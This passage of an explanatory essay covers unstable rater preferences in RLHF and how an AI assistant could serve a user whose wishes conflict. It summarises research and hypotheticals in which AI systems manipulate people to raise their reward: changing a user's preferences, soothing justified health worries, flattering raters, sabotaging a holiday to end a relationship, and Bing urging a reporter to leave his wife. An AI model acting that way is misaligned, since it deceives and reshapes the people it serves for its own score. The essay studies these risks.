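| Remove pairs where most of six reward models scored the rejected answer higher | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs where GPT-4o scored the rejected answer higher | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing the pairs that failed the vote of six reward models improved the score on all four datasets, but reversing their labels made it worse on three. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped. Many of the pairs were probably close or disputed, with no correct label.

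The scores come from another reward model, though, which may favour the same answers as the six that cleaned the data. Yeh and Li also compared the trained models' answers using GPT-4o, which is another AI judge. Their methods remove low-quality prompts or labels that AI models flag as doubtful, rather than ratings that a person would not repeat. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls the relationship between annotation quality and the trained model's performance unclear, and none of these experiments tests whether removing unstable raters improves performance.

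Removing unstable ratings can also discard useful information. If a rater thinks two answers are equally good, she should pick each about half the time, and a reward model trained on her choices will learn to score them about equally. If the company drops the pair because her choices vary, the model loses this evidence and could score the answers far apart.

### Repeating and rewording the questions

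The simplest remedy is to ask people some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items later and preferably in a different session. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

One suggestion is to give each rater at least 15 to 20 repeated items. That is usually enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to compare careful raters. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, her true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

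A company can also test whether wording affects judgements by giving raters 10% to 15% of items in two versions. Both versions must mean the same thing. A rater can answer yes to "Is this response accurate?" and no to "Is this response accurate and complete?" without being inconsistent, because the second also covers completeness. Swapping the positions of two answers is easier than writing two equivalent questions, and it identifies raters who favour whichever answer is on the left.

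Some changes to the rating task make unstable answers less likely. An "unsure" button lets raters avoid inventing an opinion. For a reply to a greeting, it may be enough to ask whether it is acceptable, rather than for a score out of 100. When an answer is accurate but rude, raters can score accuracy and tone separately, so that their verdict doesn't depend on which they notice first.

The company should show the woman who compares brief and detailed answers some of her evening pairs again in the morning, and record the time of each rating. It could then fit separate scores for the two shifts and see that her preferences reverse. It would still have to decide which scores to use, since the test doesn't show whether her morning or evening choices better reflect what chatbot users want.

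A rater can pass these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Someone who always clicks the longer answer will agree with herself perfectly, and someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the company meant "kind" may do so too. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing some raters about how they understand the criteria and checking whether different groups interpret the same question differently.

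## What an AI system should aim at when preferences are unsettled

Asking a rater the same question twice can show that her judgement has changed, but not why. The AI system itself may have caused the change. An answer can persuade the person scoring it, and an assistant that someone talks to every day has many chances to alter what he wants. If its training rewards it for satisfying his preferences, it can score higher either by satisfying his current preferences better or by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

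Suppose Martin decides every morning to quit social media but scrolls through his feed until one o'clock every night. The AI assistant on his phone can block the feed, and he has told it to help him get what he wants.

### Evidence that AI systems change minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. Elite competitive debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared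 with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

AI systems seem to be more persuasive than human debaters because they produce more text. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI system limited to human length and speed was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

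Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, an AI system raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

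One conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect. These experiments don't show whether such effects add up over the thousands of conversations Martin might have with his assistant. The researchers also instructed the systems to persuade, which is different from a system learning to influence people because this raises its score.

### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine when a system would have a reason to influence people in this way. The usual model of reinforcement learning has one reward function and a rule for how actions change the situation. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ, each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes anything in the person that affects how he judges an outcome, such as his beliefs and moods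 as well as his preferences. The rule for change then covers both the world and the person:

T(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

One of their examples is close to Martin's case. Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. We can model Martin's case with Diana's numbers. He starts as a "scroller", and each evening the assistant either blocks the feed or leaves it open. If it leaves the feed open, he is a scroller the next evening. If it blocks the feed, he sleeps well and is a "quitter" the next evening, meaning he still holds his morning view.

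| Who is judging | Score for an evening with the feed open | Score for an evening with the feed blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The scroller | 10 | −100 |
| The quitter | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Martin rates every evening, including those when he is the other version. The scroller gives a week with the feed open 70 points, and the quitter gives it −700. No plan is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

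Even if a single reward function treated Martin's cognitive state as part of the situation, the designer would still have to decide whose score to enter for each evening. One option is to enter the score Martin would give at the time, but that has problems too.

### Eight definitions of success

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose. The table applies them to Martin.

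| Objective | Whose score counts | What the assistant does | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Martin's, as he is each evening | Blocks the feed, if it plans at least three evenings ahead | It pays to turn people into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | Martin's at the end, applied to the whole period | Blocks the feed | Any influence is acceptable if he approves afterwards |
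| Initial reward | Martin's at the start | Leaves it open | It locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Martin's, as he would have been each evening without the assistant | Leaves it open | It can't aim for anything better than his natural development, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Martin's each evening, but the assistant may not alter how he develops | Leaves it open | It often permits only inaction |
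| Myopic reward | Martin's tonight, ignoring the future | Leaves it open | It limits what the system can do, and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of Martin, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than without the assistant | Leaves it open | It often permits only inaction |

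Over two evenings, blocking the feed gets a real-time reward of −100 from the scroller and then 100 from the quitter, a total of 0, while leaving it open gets 20. Over three evenings, the totals are 100 for blocking and 30 for leaving it open. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a system can change someone permanently, and the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original ever could. A system that maximises real-time reward will change them if it plans far enough ahead.

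Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to Martin's case and to that of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, but would want more once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Any objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two men alike, so if it blocks Martin's feed, which may sound right, it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A fuller description would include the fact that Bob had been misled. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system that deals with all kinds of people and topics.

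Real-time reward also assumes that a point is worth the same to both versions of Martin. If the scroller rated a blocked evening at −1,000 instead of −100, the assistant would have to plan 13 evenings ahead for blocking to be worthwhile. If the quitter could then raise his own score, and the scroller could respond in turn, the scores would never settle.

Final reward has a different weakness. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained with rewards for her later satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

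Scoring outcomes by a person's initial wishes doesn't prevent this kind of influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant that serves his initial wish persuades him to become a poet and to remain one, even after he has come to hate it.

Some current systems resemble these objectives. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to real-time reward, while RLHF, in which raters judge finished answers, is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain sycophancy, since flattering a rater is one way to win approval. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, and the examples show that each fault is possible but not how often it occurs.

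Five of the eight objectives leave Martin scrolling. The ones that seem safest leave him scrolling because they treat inaction as neutral. It isn't neutral for Martin, because if the assistant does nothing, he spends the evening on a feed whose algorithm may be trained to keep him there.

### When parts of the person disagree

We have so far described the two versions of Martin as taking turns, but they probably conflict all evening. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes a person as a set of parts with different aims, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into action. This is a toy model, and the problem it illustrates doesn't require the mind to contain several agents. In this model, an assistant could align with Martin in at least three ways.

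Martin's assistant could aim at what he asks for or does, which is the output of the process. But a clever system would learn that it can change the output by changing the balance among the parts. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, a user wants to be more productive at work, and the AI makes him care less about his friends, family and hobbies. Similarly, Martin's assistant could get him off social media by making him lose interest in the people he follows.

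The assistant could look for a better compromise among Martin's parts, such as half an hour of scrolling after dinner and none after eleven, but that would let it overrule the way Martin settles things for himself. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an AI for a nice holiday destination for himself and his partner. The AI simulates years of his inner dialogue, concludes that he would leave his partner if he thought about it longer, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up.

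The assistant could also learn a model of all of Martin, including the conflict, and then let the modelled parts think for longer. The result would depend on which parts benefit most from extra thinking. Parts with values that are easy to calculate might gain at the expense of parts with complex values.

A theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch has a similar drawback. If several parties with different beliefs share a machine, and no other policy would be better for one of them and no worse for the rest, the machine's policy must gradually favour whoever predicts its observations best. Suppose the quitter gives a probability of 0.2 that Martin will scroll each night, and the scroller gives 0.9. If they start with equal weight, after three nights of scrolling the scroller's wishes count about 91 times as much as the quitter's, since (0.9/0.2)³ ≈ 91. The quitter loses influence because he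 is too optimistic about himself, which is a poor reason to ignore what he wants. Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem a partial solution, but somewhat cruel.

Many researchers hope to leave such questions to a more capable AI. Kulveit and Hadshar argue against waiting, because existing systems already have to respond to conflicted people, whether or not anyone chose how they do so. They also consider having an AI let people deliberate for thousands of years in a protected setting. An AI that could do this reliably, without distorting the outcome, would already have to be well aligned.

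Without an explicit rule, almost any behaviour can count as aligned. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but also wanted a memorable story, which the chatbot gave him.

A more capable AI might well understand Martin's conflict better than any designer could, but it would still need a normative assumption to decide how to weigh his wish to quit against his wish to keep scrolling.

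### Current preferences

The simplest policy is to do whatever Martin wants at the time. The assistant would block the feed at eight in the morning and open it at eleven at night. This respects his authority over his own life, and nobody else has to decide whether his morning or night preference is the real one.

The policy fails when Martin's present wish is about the future. One morning he says, "Block it tonight, and don't listen if I ask you to stop." If the assistant opens the feed when he asks at eleven that night, he never had the lock he wanted in the morning, but if it refuses, it ignores what he wants at eleven.

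A defender could treat the lock as a decision Martin was entitled to make, like signing a gym contract, and let him cancel it with a day's notice. That would suit him quite well, but the result depends on the notice period. With no notice, he would cancel the lock every night to scroll. With a year's notice, a choice he made on one bad morning could bind him for a year. We can't use his current preferences to set the period, because he would choose a different one at night than in the morning.

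### Idealised preferences

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed that an AI system should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were. Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can also apply to a single person.

On this approach, the assistant would work out what Martin would choose if he were rested and well informed. This is attractive when his behaviour is based on a mistake. If he stays up because he wrongly thinks his friends expect replies before midnight, blocking the feed gives him what he would want if he knew the truth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution where people change their minds because they have learned something.

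They add that people's values can also change without anyone becoming better informed, for example when someone takes up a new way of life. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related difficulty in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and it isn't clear what would make one of them correct. Martin may come to despise his feed if he spends a month thinking alone in a cabin, but if he spends the month talking to the friends he made online, he may decide that they are the best thing in his life. He will know more than he does now in either case. Asking him which outcome he prefers doesn't help, because his answer changes between breakfast and bedtime.

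Yudkowsky's proposal addresses this by having the AI act only where the different extrapolations agree. Every well-informed Martin would probably want his phone to stop waking him at three in the morning, so the assistant could silence it. They would disagree about quitting, so the assistant would leave that decision to him. This makes the proposal much safer but gives Martin no help with the question he asked. Kulveit and Hadshar think extrapolated volition aims at the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could turn into a training objective.

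### A utility function built from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal goals, published a research agenda in 2019 for constructing a person's utility function. It starts from partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make in their heads, such as "I'd feel better tomorrow if I slept now" or "I'd hate to miss Anna's news". The system would collect, weight and combine these. Preferences about preferences would adjust the weights.

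Suppose Martin's partial preferences for scrolling add up to 6, and those for sleeping add up to 4. He also wishes he cared less about how many people like his posts. If that wish halves the weight of scrolling, sleep outweighs scrolling by 4 to 3 and the assistant blocks the feed. The plan uses thoughts Martin actually has, so it doesn't require a guess about what he would think after a month in a cabin. Its main normative assumption, that these comparisons express what he values, is also explicit.

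Kulveit and Hadshar object to relying on preferences about preferences, because these can conflict too. At night Martin wishes he worried less about being productive. If that wish halves the weight of sleep, scrolling wins 3 to 2. The system could let each side's wishes count in proportion to the weight it already has, but then the starting point may decide the result. Suppose each side uses its influence to strengthen itself, so that the odds between them are squared in every round. If the quitter starts with 60% of the weight, he has 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If he starts with 40%, he falls to 4% after three rounds.

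Armstrong could reply that he was looking for an adequate utility function, one that avoids disastrous outcomes, and never claimed there was a single correct one. This is a good answer for a phone app, because Martin could accept either result. It is less reassuring for a powerful system that maximises the function, because small differences in the weights could lead to very different lives.

### Norms for the assistant's role

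Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a learned reward function can suit a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value against another. They think an assistant that helps someone over a long period, in many areas of life, should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of aiming to satisfy that person's preferences.

A good human assistant would probably set the block Martin asked for, remind him at eleven of what he had said that morning, and open the feed if he insisted. She wouldn't lie to him about the time or take a commission from the social media company. The next day she might ask whether he wanted a stricter arrangement. People help each other like this without a theory of which self is the real one, and Carroll and colleagues take some hope from that.

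Different roles can call for different actions in the hard cases. A good butler would open the feed, for example, while a good coach would refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, but that includes social media companies, which have more legal resources than Martin and could sincerely argue that a good assistant does what it is told.

The best reply is that there needn't be one standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many AI systems with different norms, so Martin could hire the coach or the butler. He would presumably hire the coach in the morning, and somebody would still have to decide whether he could dismiss it at night. But societies already have rules for similar cases, such as cooling-off periods for contracts, which the negotiators could start from. Public norms are also easier to challenge than weights inside a utility function. This seems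 the most practical proposal for a case like Martin's, though it depends heavily on who negotiates the norms.

### Governing how preferences develop

The norms of a role could cover each thing the assistant does but not its gradual effect on Martin. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) is mainly about this kind of effect. It divides preferences into four layers, which in Martin's case might be his craving for the feed, his goal of relaxing after work, his picture of himself as someone who reads books, and the value he places on friendship. Kanwal and Tran would judge a system by how it influences these layers over time. They want a person's values to develop in a way that is coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation and empowering when the future is uncertain.

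An assistant designed this way might wait a minute before opening the feed, suggest phoning a friend instead, and ask Martin every month whether he likes how his evenings are changing. It would judge its success more by whether his craving was fading than by how many evenings it had blocked the feed.

The case for this approach is that a system people use every day will affect their habits whatever it does. Designers who ignore this still shape people, but they don't check the results. Schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, often with wide support.

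People's approval of a system is a weak safeguard because the system could produce that approval itself. Alice was satisfied in the end, and people tend to infer that they like what they have been doing, so Martin may come to endorse whatever evenings the assistant gives him. Coherence is also a weak safeguard unless someone defines it. If it means stability, Martin already has it, because he has wanted to quit every morning for years. If it means consistency, he could achieve it by giving up either social media or the wish to quit.

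Kanwal and Tran's other conditions offer some protection. Alice's assistant soothed worries that were justified, so it would fail the test of evidence. A developer could also tell Martin how his wants had changed, switch the assistant off for a month, and then ask whether he approved. This would catch some manipulation, but it wouldn't help the developer choose between two honest influences that Martin would approve of equally, such as the cabin and the online friends.

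### Dropping human values as the target

Some people doubt that humans have stable values for a machine to learn. They think "Martin values friendship" can be a useful summary of what he does and says even if nothing in his brain corresponds to it. The summary might also fail in a new situation. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theological students passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. The students' values would have been a poor guide to who stopped, since 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

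This experiment shows that values predict behaviour badly in some situations, but a hurried student can still value kindness and regret walking past. The sceptics suggest making AI safe by other means, such as limiting what it can do or confining it, and that suggestion doesn't depend on whether they are right about this.

One reader of *The self-unalignment problem* suggests that an AI system should do what people tell it and avoid damage, because death, injury and the destruction of civilisation are easier to define than a good life. Martin's assistant would then block or open the feed whenever he told it to, and refuse only harmful commands. It would not need a theory of what he really wants. If its training also didn't reward his satisfaction, it would have less reason to change him.

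Another reader replies that people also disagree about what counts as damage, such as whether copying a mind into a computer would kill the person, or whether leg-lengthening surgery harms the patient. Instructions can conflict just as preferences do, as when Martin told the assistant not to listen to him later.

A defender can answer that people only have to agree on the worst harms, which is much easier than agreeing on how to live. That agreement is probably enough for a tool that can only block an app. But a system that can out-argue champion debaters could do harm by slowly changing what people want, without injuring anyone. Whoever writes a rule against damage would have to decide which of those changes count, and would need some view of what is good for people like Martin to do so.
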